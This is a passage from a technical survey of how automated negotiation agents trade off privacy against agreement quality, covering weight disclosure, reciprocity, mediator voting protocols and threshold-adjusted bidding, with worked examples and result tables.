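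In the example, the buyer's second offer lowers its request by two levels for air conditioning and by three each for the speakers and the CD player, which gives them 3, 1 and 1 points respectively. The buyer's weights on the tow bar and price total 0.765, leaving 0.235 for these three items. The dealer divides this in proportion to the points, estimating a weight of 3/5 of 0.235, or 0.141, for air conditioning and 0.047 for each of the other two. The true weights are 0.176 for air conditioning and 0.029 for each of the others.

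The formula printed in the paper doesn't match the worked example. It multiplies each accessory's share of the points by the sum of the known weights, which would put air conditioning at 0.459 and bring the five weights to a total of 1.53. The sum must be a misprint for the remaining weight, which the example uses. Jonker, Robu and Treur (2007), in *An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information*, print the same formula but explain that it is meant to keep the total at 1.

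The calculation also treats the buyer's price weight as known, although the example counts only the tow bar's weight as disclosed. The dealer can therefore work out the fourth accessory weight by subtraction if the buyer discloses the other three.

With the estimates, the dealer concedes more selectively. It moves 50% of the way towards the buyer's request on air conditioning but only 13% on the speakers, which matter more to the dealer. If it had divided the 0.235 equally, it would have moved 44% and 18%.

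### What the disclosed weights achieved

Jonker and Robu ran 96 negotiations, varying the number of weights disclosed, whether the dealer used the buyer's offers to estimate the undisclosed weights, and how much the two sides' preferences differed. The later paper gives the utilities for one case, in which the buyer cared more about the tow bar and air conditioning, and the dealer cared more about the other two accessories.

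| Weights disclosed | Dealer learns from offers | Buyer's utility | Dealer's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | 0.865 | 0.842 | 1.707 |
| One | No | 0.868 | 0.841 | 1.709 |
| One | Yes | 0.907 | 0.919 | 1.826 |
| Two | No | 0.883 | 0.872 | 1.755 |
| Two | Yes | 0.907 | 0.919 | 1.826 |
| Three | Yes or no | 0.914 | 0.902 | 1.816 |

Disclosing one weight or learning from offers achieved almost nothing alone, but together they raised the total by 7%. The buyer gave up the speakers and CD player in return for a better tow bar and a lower price. This agreement was very close to the Pareto frontier (the set of Pareto-efficient agreements), which the researchers calculated afterwards from both utility functions. Disclosing a second weight added nothing. With three weights disclosed, the agreement was Pareto-efficient, but the total was slightly lower and the dealer did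 slightly worse.

The gains depended on how much the two sides' weights differed. They reached about 10% when the sides disagreed about all four accessories and 3–4% when they disagreed about two. When the weights were the same, disclosure changed nothing because there were no beneficial trade-offs to find. The gains from learning may also be smaller in other negotiations, since Jonker and Robu tuned the points in tests on the same car sale.

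Both papers assume cooperative agents, such as departments of one company or a dealer that wants the buyer to come back. The rule that weights sum to 1 discourages simple exaggeration. If the buyer claimed a weight of 0.30 on the tow bar, the dealer would move 55% of the way on it instead of 51%, but only 42% on air conditioning instead of 50%. The agents also break off negotiations if the other side concedes too little. But neither paper proves that honesty is an agent's best policy. When more than 70 students negotiated against a version of the agents that did not learn from offers, about four deliberately manipulated them, and according to Jonker and colleagues, the others did not try to.

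### Publishing utilities round by round

When the value an agent places on one issue depends on how others are settled, a few weights can't describe its preferences, so it has to disclose its utilities for particular combinations. In *Distributed Private Constraint Optimization Problem*, Silaghi, Doshi and colleagues proposed merging privacy loss and solution quality into a single criterion, so that an agent can weigh one against the other. *DisCSPs with Privacy Recast as Planning Problems* describes agents that quit when the privacy they expect to lose is worth more to them than a solution.

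Matsui's *A Study on Negotiation for Revealed Information* (2021) applies this trade-off one round at a time. In the main experiments, ten agents each choose one of four options, one of which is to stay out and get nothing. Twenty pairs of agents affect each other, and each agent in a pair has its own utility, from 10 to 50, for every combination of the pair's choices. Publishing a utility has a privacy cost of 1 to 5.

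In each round, the agents select options to publish. If two connected agents select options 2 and 3, each publishes its utility for that combination. They then find the best agreement that relies only on published utilities. Matsui's earlier version stopped at the first complete solution, but in this one agents keep publishing as long as they expect the agreement to be worth more to them than the privacy they give up.

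An agent can't know the benefit in advance, because it depends on what the other agents choose. A cautious estimate counts only the utility of the agent's own option by itself. An optimistic estimate adds the utilities that depend on its neighbours' choices, and a middle estimate averages the two. All three subtract the loss of privacy. The table shows averages over ten random problems in which publishing a higher utility gives up more privacy.

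| Estimate of the benefit | Utilities published | Optimality rate | Utility per agent after privacy costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 29% | 91% | 134 |
| Middle | 86% | 99% | 88 |
| Optimistic | 100% | 100% | 77 |

Publishing the first 29% of the utilities was therefore enough to get most of the value. Whether the rest were worth publishing depends on the assumed privacy costs. If every privacy cost were a tenth as large, publishing all the utilities would yield 167 per agent, compared with 159 for publishing the same 29%.

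Which utilities the agents published also affected the optimality rate. The agents in the table weighed expected utility against privacy cost. Matsui also tested rules that ignored utility and considered only privacy costs and how many related utilities were still unpublished. With the cautious estimate, agents using these rules published more, about 36%, but had an optimality rate of only 86% to 88%. When Matsui reversed the privacy costs, so that the best combinations had the lowest costs, agents using the original rule published 38% and had an optimality rate of 96%.

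To test fairness, Matsui had the agents prioritise the worst-off agent instead of maximising the total utility. With the cautious estimate, this raised the lowest utility from 97.4 to 110.5 and reduced the total by only 0.2%. When the agents published all their utilities, it raised the lowest utility from 103.0 to 126.6 but reduced the total by 3.5%. The loss of privacy was less evenly shared. Under the original rule with the cautious estimate, the most open agent published 43% of its utilities on average and the least open published 18%.

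These percentages exclude the summary information that agents exchange while deciding what to publish. Like any revealed rate, they also exclude what an observer could infer. Matsui prefers partial publication to complete secrecy because selfish agents need some information to understand why they should accept an agreement. But the framework does not check whether agents publish their true utilities.

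### Matching what the other side discloses

An agent that discloses first may get no information in return. One remedy is to reply to each message with about as much information as it contained. Debenham and Simoff (2005), in *An agents establishes trust with equitable information revelation*, proposed this as a way to build trust, because a negotiation can break down if one side thinks the other is acting unfairly. Sierra and Debenham (2008), in *Information-based Deliberation*, call the strategy "equitable information gain".

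The information in a message is how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty, measured as entropy. Suppose A and B from the three-issue example know each other's weights but not which weight belongs to which issue. Each considers the six possible orders of the other's issues equally likely, an uncertainty of 2.58 bits. If B says that it cares most about warranty, two orders remain and A has gained 1.58 bits. A can match this by saying that it cares most about price. They now know enough to give price to A and warranty to B. Delivery is worth 0.3 to each, so whoever gets it, their total utility is 1.4, the highest possible. If B had said only that it preferred delivery to price, A would have gained one bit, and a fair reply would have been to say which of two issues A preferred.

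Equal amounts of information can differ in value. Learning that a buyer's limit is above $50 helps a seller more than learning that it is odd. Sierra and Debenham acknowledge this with the example of a negotiator who wins a contract but has to mention a plan to close an office in Girona. Nobody can judge the value of that disclosure without knowing how the other side will use it, so they tell agents to consider the relationship instead. An agent tracks how much each side knows about the other, how even the exchange has been and how close a relationship it wants. It should say as little as possible in its opening message, since it does not yet know the other side's position.

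An agent should also watch for leaks. In another of Sierra and Debenham's examples, an agent sells a case of wine at cost and asks the buyer to keep the price secret. A stranger then asks for a quote and rejects the market price, and moments later the first buyer orders another case at cost. The seller has reason to suspect the two have talked. Sierra and Debenham give formulas for updating such suspicions but report no experiments.

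### Can reciprocity keep agents honest?

A false statement reduces the receiver's uncertainty as much as a true one if the receiver believes it, so matching the amount of information exchanged does not by itself reward honesty. Sierra and Debenham's agents discount messages from senders that have been unreliable. This works for claims that later events confirm or refute, such as a promised delivery date, but an agent rarely sees the true weights in another's utility function. Debenham and Simoff's agent tries to give the "impression of fair play" while making claims meant to influence its opponent's preferences.

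Reciprocity can even help a liar, who can wait for the other side's honest disclosure and then claim to have the same preferences (the fixed-pie lie). Gratch and colleagues compared this lie with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of two agents' rankings of five issues. The lie never left the liar worse off. If the issues were divisible, it always helped unless the two rankings were identical. Making both sides disclose at the same time would force the liar to guess the other side's preferences.

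Repeated dealings can give agents a reason to be honest if lies are sometimes discovered. Suppose A and B expect to negotiate a series of similar deals. Each gets 0.7 per deal if both disclose honestly, while an agent that tells the fixed-pie lie gets 0.9. If the other agent discovers the lie, both stop disclosing and split every issue in half in later deals, which gives each 0.5. The liar gains 0.2 once and, if caught, loses 0.2 on every later deal. If there is always a 90% chance of another deal, they can expect nine more, so honesty is the better choice when the chance of discovery is above one in nine. If the chance of another deal is only 50%, they can expect one more, and even certain discovery only cancels the gain. In a single negotiation, there are no later deals on which the liar could lose.

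When a document such as a medical record or a university transcript can prove what an agent discloses, the other side does not need to trust the agent. *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011) examines bargaining in which agents may stay silent but cannot lie. Two players trade coloured chips that they need to reach their goals on a board. Each player knows that the other's goal is in one of two equally likely locations, and both decide at the same time whether to reveal their own goal's true location. One player then proposes a trade, and the other can accept it or make a single counteroffer.

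Their software agent predicted people's responses from records of human play and revealed its goal only when it expected to benefit. It scored higher and reached agreement more often than both people and an agent that played equilibrium strategies. Some of its advantage came from people who had revealed their goals, because they tended to accept offers that favoured the agent. According to the journal version, *A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (2014), people still did better against the agent than against each other. In *An Agent Design for Repeated Negotiation and Information Revelation with People*, Peled, Gal and Kraus (2013) built an agent for repeated negotiations that learned to reveal its information gradually, which improved its own results.

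## Voting on a mediator's drafts

A mediator can write complete drafts for agents to vote on, so that the agents negotiate without describing their preferences or making proposals. The mediator starts with no information about their utility functions. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) compares this process to preference elicitation, in which a program works out what someone wants by asking questions. A vote discloses less than a bid that states a utility, but the mediator may need hundreds of votes, and agents can vote falsely.

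### Accepting and rejecting drafts

Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated two agents negotiating over 100 clauses, each either in or out of the contract, which allows about 10³⁰ possible contracts. When both clauses in a pair were included, they raised or lowered an agent's utility by a random amount, so the value of a clause depended on which others were in the contract.

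The mediator starts with a random contract, changes one clause at random and asks both agents to vote. If both accept, the change stays. If either rejects it, the mediator returns to the last contract both accepted and tries another change. This continues for a fixed number of drafts.

Klein and colleagues compared two kinds of agents. A "hill-climber" accepts a draft only if it is better for the agent than the last contract both accepted. An "annealer" also accepts some losses to escape local peaks, as in simulated annealing, with probability

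P = e^(−ΔU/T)

where ΔU is the utility it would lose and T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. An annealer accepts a loss of 5 points 61% of the time when T is 10, but less than 1% of the time when T is 1. It therefore takes most of its risks early and ends up behaving like a hill-climber.

The table gives each agent's utility as a share of the highest it could get from any contract.

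| Agents | Optimality rate | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 86% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Hill-climber and annealer | 86% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Two annealers | 98% | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Two hill-climbers soon run out of changes that help both of them. In one typical run, the mediator found only two such changes. Two annealers do much better, but each could gain by switching to hill-climbing. Against an annealer, a hill-climber gets 0.99, while a second annealer would get 0.84. Against a hill-climber, a second hill-climber gets 0.73, while an annealer would get 0.51. Hill-climbing is the better choice in both cases, yet two hill-climbers each get less than two annealers would, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

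An annealer could protect itself by watching how often the other agent accepts drafts and switching to hill-climbing if the rate is low. But the difference between a hill-climber's acceptance rate and an annealer's became clear only after several hundred drafts, and the first 100 drafts had already determined 40% to 60% of the final social welfare. Starting at a lower temperature also protected the annealer, but the resulting agreements were only slightly better than those between hill-climbers.

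### Strong and weak votes

Klein and colleagues solved this problem by having the mediator take the risks. The agents remain hill-climbers, but the mediator sometimes builds on a draft they rejected, and does so less often as time passes. With plain votes, this still produced much worse agreements than two annealers did, because the mediator could not tell a change that hurt one agent a little and helped the other a lot from one that did the reverse.

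They therefore let agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong accept counts as 1, a weak accept as 0, a weak reject as −1 and a strong reject as −2. The mediator adds the two votes and keeps the change if the total is at least 0, so a strong accept can override a weak reject. The optimality rate rose to about 99%. Finer scales brought no further improvement, according to a companion article, *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (2003).

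The three-issue example shows why the extra information matters. A's weights are 0.6 for price, 0.3 for delivery and 0.1 for warranty, and B's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the first draft favors A on delivery and warranty and B on price, so that it is worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B. With plain votes, two hill-climbers never leave this draft, because switching any single issue to the other side hurts one of them.

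Now suppose the agents mark a vote as strong when the issue is worth more than 0.3 to them. Moving price to A passes because A strongly accepts and B weakly rejects. Moving warranty to B passes for the same reason. Moving delivery to B fails because it gets only a weak accept and a weak reject. A ends with 0.9 and B with 0.5, and the total rises from 0.6 to 1.4, the highest possible. In exchange, each agent has disclosed which issue matters most to it.

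### How false votes pay

An agent can gain by marking every vote as strong. If A does this in the example, it still wins price, but its strong reject now stops warranty from moving to B, so A ends up with everything. The table shows A's utility followed by B's and leaves out the mediator's occasional random acceptances.

| | B honest | B exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| A honest | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.0, 1.0 |
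| A exaggerates | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.2 |

Strong votes again create a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but if both exaggerate, they remain stuck on the first draft.

Klein and colleagues found the same pattern with 100 clauses. Limiting the number of strong votes didn't help, because an exaggerator could save them for the end. A limit on overrides, the changes that go through against one agent's vote, did work. Neither agent could ever be more than three overrides ahead of the other.

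| Votes | Utilities without the limit | Utilities with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.84 each | 0.84 each |
| One exaggerates | Exaggerator 0.93, honest agent 0.66 | Exaggerator 0.78, honest agent 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 each | 0.79 each |

When overrides are limited, an agent does better by being honest, whether its opponent is honest or exaggerates, and the optimality rate between honest agents is still 98%. An honest agent uses its overrides on changes that help it a lot, while an exaggerator wastes many on small gains.

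The result held for agents that exaggerated all the time, at random or only near the end. But the simulations tested only one kind of lie, exaggeration, and Klein and colleagues left a formal proof for future work. The limit also has no effect in a short negotiation like the three-issue example, where A needs only one override to win everything.

### What the votes disclose

Eight possible agreements can be ranked in 40,320 ways. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of remaining rankings, so finding an agent's full ranking can take 16 answers. But if the mediator knows that A's utility is additive and that A wants to win every issue, only 12 rankings are possible, leaving aside ties. The mediator then needs at most four answers, up to three to rank the three issues by importance and one to find out whether the most important issue outweighs the other two together.

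The mediator would have to choose its questions carefully, because changing one issue at a time and asking for plain votes would reveal nothing new here. It already knows that A accepts any change that gives it an issue and rejects any change that takes one away.

Ranking every contract in the 100-clause negotiation would take more than 10³² answers. A mediator that knew how the utilities were built would need only 5,050 numbers, one for each clause and each pair of clauses. The experiments used 2,500 drafts, and a vote with a strength carries at most two bits, so each agent disclosed at most 5,000 bits. That is less than one bit per number, which is enough to estimate the utility function roughly but not to recover it exactly.

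Better agreements required more votes. Hill-climbers typically settled after about 100 drafts and annealers after about 800, and Klein and colleagues point out that every extra draft reveals more about the agents.

Some of this information also reaches the counterpart. Under the plain rule, an agent that accepted a draft can see whether the next one builds on it. If it doesn't, the other agent must have rejected the draft. The Take it or Leave it protocol uses encryption. In a protocol without encryption, the mediator sees every vote. It could also ignore votes selectively to favour one side.

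Klein and colleagues therefore designed a version without a mediator. The two agents take turns proposing a change to one clause, and the other agent votes on it. If the vote is no, a dice roll that both can see determines whether the change goes through anyway. Each agent starts with two tokens and must hand one over whenever it overrides the other. This version also reached 99% of the optimum, in about 200 exchanges. The agents disclose fewer reactions, but they disclose them directly to each other, and each proposal shows which change the proposer wants most.

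Wi-Fi networks are a more practical test. In *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019), two agents vote on drafts that each assign a radio channel to every access point. *Comparing mediated and unmediated agent based negotiation* (2022) found that protocols without a mediator did about as well as mediated ones on social welfare, Nash product and fairness, with better privacy and less communication.

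### Better, worse or the same

A mediator that remembers the agents' reactions can write better drafts. In a protocol from Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker's *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback*, the mediator changes one issue at a time, and each agent says whether the new draft is better than, worse than or the same as the previous one. Suppose friends are planning a holiday, and one prefers Barcelona to Paris, likes Paris and Rome equally, and prefers Rome to Budapest. The mediator can deduce that this friend also prefers Barcelona to Rome, and both Barcelona and Paris to Budapest.

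The mediator turns these comparisons into a score for each value of each issue, adding one for "better" and subtracting one for "worse". After rescaling the scores, it looks for the values whose scores have the highest product across all the agents. In one version of the protocol, the agents then vote on the resulting drafts.

Aydoğan and colleagues tested this on planning a party, with six issues and 3,072 possible agreements. With a limit of 50 rounds, both versions reached a higher average product of utilities than Klein and colleagues' original protocol. With 500 rounds, annealers did better, but the version with a final vote needed only about 30 rounds. Learning preferences gave reasonably good agreements with far fewer reactions, though the mediator built an explicit model of each agent.

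The method assumes that issues are independent, and its scores rank only the values within each issue. In the three-issue example, A and B each answer "better" whenever they gain an issue, so price, delivery and warranty look alike to the mediator. The mediator cannot discover that A should get price and B should get warranty. The method is more useful when an issue has a compromise value that everyone likes fairly well.

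### Moving both sides step by step

When issues can vary continuously, a mediator can look for small changes that help everyone. *Searching for Joint Gains in Multi-Party Negotiations* (Ehtamo, Kettunen and Hämäläinen, 2001) presents a method that moves towards a Pareto-efficient agreement without asking the parties for their full utility functions. *Mediation Process Tasks in Preference Identification* divides each step into two series of pairwise comparisons. The first series finds each party's most preferred direction. The mediator then calculates a direction that benefits everyone, and the second series finds how far each party would like to move in it.

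For two parties, the mediator scales both preferred directions to the same length and adds them. Suppose A and B can split each issue and start with half of everything, so that each has 0.5. A would most like to raise its shares of price, delivery and warranty in the ratio 6:3:1. B would most like to lower A's shares in the ratio 2:3:5. The sum is

(0.88, 0.44, 0.15) + (−0.32, −0.49, −0.81) = (0.56, −0.05, −0.66)

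A should get more price and B more warranty, while delivery hardly changes. If they move in this direction until A has no warranty left, A's utility is about 0.69 and B's about 0.68. This one step raises the total from 1.0 to 1.37, or 98% of the maximum.

That step could also reveal all of A's weights. The mediator can read them exactly from the ratio 6:3:1. The joint direction lies halfway between the two agents' preferred directions, so B can work out A's direction, and therefore A's weights, by reflecting its own direction across the joint one. As with the counteroffer that revealed B's weights, this works only if each extra share of an issue is worth as much as the last.

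*Searching for Joint Gains in Automated Negotiations* (Vo and Padgham, 2007) extends the method to cases where the two sides want nearly opposite things or the draft has reached the limit of what is possible. The mediator then tries to improve one agent's utility while holding the other's constant. For issues with a limited list of options, agents must reveal much more to the mediator. It asks each agent for its full utility function over those issues, which it does not share with the other agent.

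### When truthful answers pay

Vo and Padgham show that an agent can gain by lying about a single issue. Suppose agent 1 values four options at 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If both are honest, a mediator that maximises the sum or the product picks one of the middle options. If agent 1 claims that only the fourth has any value, the mediator picks that one, which gives agent 1 a value of 1 and agent 2 a value of 0.4.

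They state that honesty is an equilibrium if no issue matters more to an agent than all the others together, but they include no proof, and the condition is not enough for these two rules. Suppose the agents negotiate over two equally important issues, each with the same four options and values. If agent 1 tells the same lie about both, a mediator using the sum or the product again gives agent 1 its favourite option on each.

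Vo and Padgham also propose a rule that is harder to manipulate. The mediator chooses the Pareto-efficient agreement that gives the better-off agent the least utility. Under this rule, agent 1's lie in the single-issue example would produce a tie between its best and worst options. They state that honesty is an equilibrium if agents are unsure of each other's preferences, but note that total utility is often lower.

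### Choosing branches instead of drafts

Li and colleagues replace complete drafts with a tree of partial agreements. Each level of the tree settles one more issue. In each round, each agent secretly chooses one branch, and no agent may choose the same branch twice. Once both agents have chosen the same branch, it opens to show the options for the next issue. An agent always chooses the branch containing the best agreement it could still reach.

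Suppose A and B settle price first, then delivery, then warranty. A first chooses the branch where A wins price, and B chooses the branch where B does. In the second round, each can choose only the other branch, so both branches open. By the sixth round, both have chosen the complete agreement in which A wins only price. It is worth 0.6 to A and 0.8 to B, the highest total possible.

The agents never state a utility or a ranking, but when a branch opens, an agent that had already chosen it learns that the other has now chosen it too. The agents disclose a little more in a second phase, when each names any remaining agreements that it considers as good as the one they found, or cannot compare with it. The other agent may then switch to one of these.

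Li and colleagues prove that the result is Pareto-efficient. If another agreement were better for both agents, both would have chosen the branches leading to it first. The second phase deals with agreements that are better for one agent and no worse for the other.

They tested the protocol on random preferences in which the best value for one issue could depend on others. With 100 two-valued issues, each agent considered an average of 155 complete agreements out of 2¹⁰⁰ and made 411 private comparisons, and the first phase took 168 rounds. With 25 issues of up to five values each, 38 agreements and 53 rounds were enough. But an agent must be able to find its best agreement within any branch. That was easy for the preferences in these tests, but in Klein and colleagues' contracts, even finding one's own best agreement is hard.

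The proof also assumes that agents choose their best branch first, but an agent that knows the other's preferences can gain by choosing another first. In the three-issue example, A could delay choosing price alone by using its turns on other branches, while B worked down its own list until it was ready to give up delivery as well. A would then get 0.9 instead of 0.6, or an even chance of either if B broke a tie the other way.

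## Bidding regions of acceptable agreements to a mediator

A mediator that collects votes learns how agents react to one draft at a time. It can search more directly if agents tell it which agreements they like and how much they value them. *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (Ito, Hattori and Klein, 2007) proposed a protocol of this kind, which Fujita calls basic bidding, for interdependent issues. Each agent bids on regions of agreements, and the mediator looks for agreements that fall inside a bid from every agent.

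### From samples to bids

The agents have utility functions built from constraints, so an agreement earns points for every constraint it satisfies. Suppose agent A negotiates over two issues, each with values from 0 to 9, and has three constraints:

- 55 points if issue 1 is between 3 and 7 and issue 2 is between 4 and 6
- 30 points if issue 1 is between 5 and 9
- 70 points if issue 1 is between 0 and 2 and issue 2 is between 0 and 3

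Agent A first samples agreements at random, because a realistic utility function covers too many to check them all. Suppose it picks the agreement with issue 1 at 4 and issue 2 at 5, which earns 55 points. A then runs a short round of simulated annealing to look for a better agreement nearby. Raising issue 1 to 5 also satisfies the second constraint and raises the total to 85. The search has to be short because a longer one would carry every sample to A's single best agreement and miss the smaller peaks. In the experiments, agents took 200 samples per issue and adjusted each one for 30 steps.

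A turns each peak it finds into a bid if the peak's value meets a threshold. The bid covers every agreement that satisfies the same constraints as the peak. Here, A bids 85 on the nine agreements with issue 1 between 5 and 7 and issue 2 between 4 and 6, and 70 on the twelve agreements that satisfy its third constraint. If the threshold is 50, A makes no bid on agreements worth 30.

Suppose B bids 60 on agreements with issue 1 between 7 and 9 and issue 2 between 2 and 4, and 80 on those with issue 1 between 1 and 4 and issue 2 between 3 and 6. The mediator tries every combination of one bid from each agent. A's bid of 85 and B's bid of 60 share one agreement, for a total of 145. A's bid of 70 and B's bid of 80 share two agreements, for a total of 150, so the mediator picks one of those two. Each agent then pays the mediator the value of its winning bid.

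The number of bid combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and 20 bids each, the mediator would have to check about ten trillion combinations. Ito and colleagues therefore capped the total at 6.4 million, which allows 2,530 bids each for two agents, 186 for three, 23 for five and only 5 for ten. With so few bids, agents leave out regions where they could have agreed. *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2008) reports that about 40% of negotiations failed with five agents and seven issues.

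Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues found that sampling and bidding did drastically worse when utility functions were highly nonlinear. If an agent's best peaks are narrow, its highest-utility bids cover few agreements and are unlikely to overlap with anyone else's. They propose weighing a bid's utility against its chance of leading to a deal. This probably reduces privacy somewhat, since a bid with a better chance of overlapping tends to cover more agreements.

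### What the bids disclose

The mediator in the example now knows where A's two peaks are and that A values one 15 points above the other, and it has the same kind of information about B. A short bid can disclose the utility of many agreements. If there were eight more issues with ten values each, and A's constraints did not involve them, A's bid of 85 would still consist of two ranges and a number, but it would cover 900 million agreements.

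The agents do not see each other's bids, but they can infer something about them from the result. Because the mediator passed over A's bid of 85, A can conclude that B either made no bid that overlapped with it or bid at least 15 points less there than on the winning agreement.

Fujita points out that basic bidding is certain to find the highest social welfare only if every agent samples all its agreements and sets its threshold to zero. The bids would then reveal each agent's complete utility function. A higher threshold keeps more of the function private but makes the bids less likely to overlap. Fujita's later protocols use secret sharing to hide the values from the mediator as well.

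### Lowering demands in proportion to secrecy

With a fixed low threshold, agents disclose mediocre agreements even when they could have agreed on better ones. Fujita, Ito and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Implementing A Threshold Adjusting Mechanism in Very Complex Negotiations*, start with a high threshold and lower it only if no bids overlap. Whoever has revealed least must lower its threshold most:

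reduction for agent i = C × (S − Aᵢ) / S

Here Aᵢ is the agent's revealed area, S is the sum of all the agents' revealed areas, and C is a step size that the designer chooses. Suppose C is 200 and three agents have revealed areas of 100, 300 and 600, so S is 1,000. The first agent lowers its threshold by 200 × 900/1,000, or 180, the second by 140, and the third by 80.

With three agents, the reductions always add up to twice the step, so if one agent makes a smaller reduction, the others must make larger ones. The agents then bid again, and the mediator checks only the combinations that include a new bid. This repeats until some bids overlap or agents refuse to go below their reservation values. If no agent has bid, S is zero and the formula is undefined, so a designer needs another rule for that case.

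An agent can also work out S from the size of the reduction it must make. For example, if it has revealed 100 agreements and must lower its threshold by 180 when the step is 200, then S is 1,000. If there are only two agents, each can calculate exactly how much the other has revealed.

### What threshold adjustment saved

Fujita and colleagues tested the method with three agents and 2 to 10 issues, and ran 100 negotiations with random utility functions in each condition. The method's thresholds started at 900 and could fall to 200, while basic bidding used a threshold of 200 from the start.

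Threshold adjustment gave far lower revealed rates than basic bidding, even when basic bidding had a cap on the number of bids. The optimality rate fell by at most about 0.1 in negotiations with three to seven issues. The mediator also had much less work. Under basic bidding without a cap, the program could not check all the combinations once there were more than six issues. *Using Autonomous Threshold Adjustment to Enable Multi-Party Negotiations with Multiple Interdependent Issues* (Fujita, Ito and Hattori, 2008) also reports that less private information was revealed and less computation was needed.

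The revealed rate fell as the number of issues rose, but Fujita and colleagues confirm that the revealed area still grew. It grew more slowly than the number of possible agreements, which each extra issue multiplies by ten. If adding one issue lowered the rate from 10% to 5%, for example, agents would be disclosing five times as many utilities.

It is also hard to say how much of the saving came from the formula, because any protocol that starts at 900 and stops at the first overlap will disclose less than one that starts at 200. Isolating the formula's effect would have required a condition in which all agents lowered their thresholds by the same amount, and the experiment had none. The formula should make disclosure more even across agents. With three issues, the standard deviation of the agents' revealed areas was much lower than under basic bidding, though smaller areas alone would explain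 some of that.

### Small steps and missed deals

Smaller steps disclose less but can miss better agreements. Suppose three agents have bids that overlap at three agreements, if their thresholds are low enough:

| Agreement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 900 | 900 | 400 | 2,200 |
| Q | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| R | 950 | 950 | 210 | 2,110 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the agents' revealed areas stay equal, so each agent lowers its threshold by two-thirds of the step in every round.

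| Rule | Thresholds when a deal appears | Reductions needed | Agreement | Optimality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 50 | 600 | 9 | Q | 82% |
| Step of 200 | 500 | 3 | Q | 82% |
| Step of 400 | 367 | 2 | P | 100% |
| Fixed threshold | 200 | 0 | P | 100% |

With a step of 50, the agents stop at Q and never disclose any agreement worth less than 600 to them. With a step of 400, they jump past 600 to 367, so the mediator sees both P and Q and picks the better one. Fujita and colleagues explain their results the same way, saying that agents using small steps miss agreements with a high total but very little value to one of them.

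Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. When thresholds fall together in small steps, the first agreement to appear is roughly the one best for the worst-off agent. Agent 3 gets 600 from Q but only 400 from P. The agents therefore get some equality as well as privacy in exchange for the lost social welfare.

### Letting the most open agents negotiate

Threshold adjustment still requires every agent to bid. In the representative-based protocol, only a few agents bid, and the rest answer yes or no. In *Representative-based Protocol for Multiple Interdependent Issue Negotiation Problems*, Fujita, Ito and Klein took the idea from parliaments, where representatives reach agreements on behalf of everyone else.

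Each agent first declares how large an area it could reveal, and the mediator appoints those with the largest areas as representatives. The representatives search for overlaps among their own bids and propose these to the others. An agent accepts any proposal worth more to it than its reservation value. If no proposal satisfies everyone, all agents adjust their thresholds by the same formula as before, and the mediator chooses representatives again. An agent that was not a representative in one round lowers its threshold further, so it is more likely to be one in the next.

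Two representatives can submit 2,530 bids each under the same cap that would limit five agents to 23 each. Asking the remaining agents for a yes or no adds little work, however many there are. It also removes one cause of failure in basic bidding, where an agreement counts only if every agent has found it and bid on it. An agent that only has to answer yes or no can accept an agreement it would never have found itself.

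The representatives have less privacy than the other agents, and possibly less than they would have under basic bidding, where only the mediator sees the bids. Fujita and colleagues have the representatives run the search themselves, so at least one of them must see another's bids.

### The results with representatives

The experiments used two representatives and the same kind of random utility functions as before. With three agents, the revealed rate was lower than under threshold adjustment alone, because the representatives did most of the disclosing and usually found a deal sooner. With three issues, the optimality rate was within about 0.05 of the rate under basic bidding. The failure rate stayed close to zero as the number of agents grew, while under basic bidding it rose sharply once the cap on bids took effect.

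The drop in failures outweighs the small loss in optimality. When basic bidding failed 40% of the time, its average optimality rate could not exceed 60% if failures count as zero. But the 40% comes from a test with seven issues, while the near-zero failure rates come from tests with three and five. Fujita (2010) later wrote that the representative-based protocol coped well with more agents but not well enough with more issues.

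Fujita and colleagues also tested the protocol with up to 100 agents and four issues, and its agreements had an optimality rate above 80% throughout. To make agreement possible among so many agents, the researchers first gave all of them a shared region of agreements worth more than their thresholds. The protocol can therefore handle 100 agents when such a region exists, but the test does not show how often 100 agents with unrelated preferences would agree.

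In a test with seven agents and three issues, Fujita found that adding representatives improved agreements until there were so many that the cap on bids began to restrict bidding and failures rose steeply.

Utilities were less equal than under basic bidding because representatives did better than the agents they represented. In the three-agent example, suppose agents 1 and 2 are the representatives and their thresholds are still at 900. Both P and R are acceptable to them, and they propose R because it gives them a combined utility of 1,900 instead of 1,800. Agent 3's reservation value is 200, as in the experiments, so it accepts R for a utility of 210. The optimality rate is 96%, and agent 3 has disclosed almost nothing, but agent 3 would have got 400 under basic bidding and 600 under threshold adjustment with small steps.

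Fujita argues in defence that every agent still gets more than its reservation value. That guarantees little in these experiments, where a single constraint on three issues could be worth up to 300 points, so an agent might accept a deal that satisfied only one of its constraints. Fujita and colleagues concede that the comparison with parliaments is loose, because members of a parliament are supposed to know what their voters want, while these representatives' utility functions are "purely idiosyncratic to them". Changing representatives between rounds helps only if the negotiation lasts more than one round.

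### Whether honest bids pay

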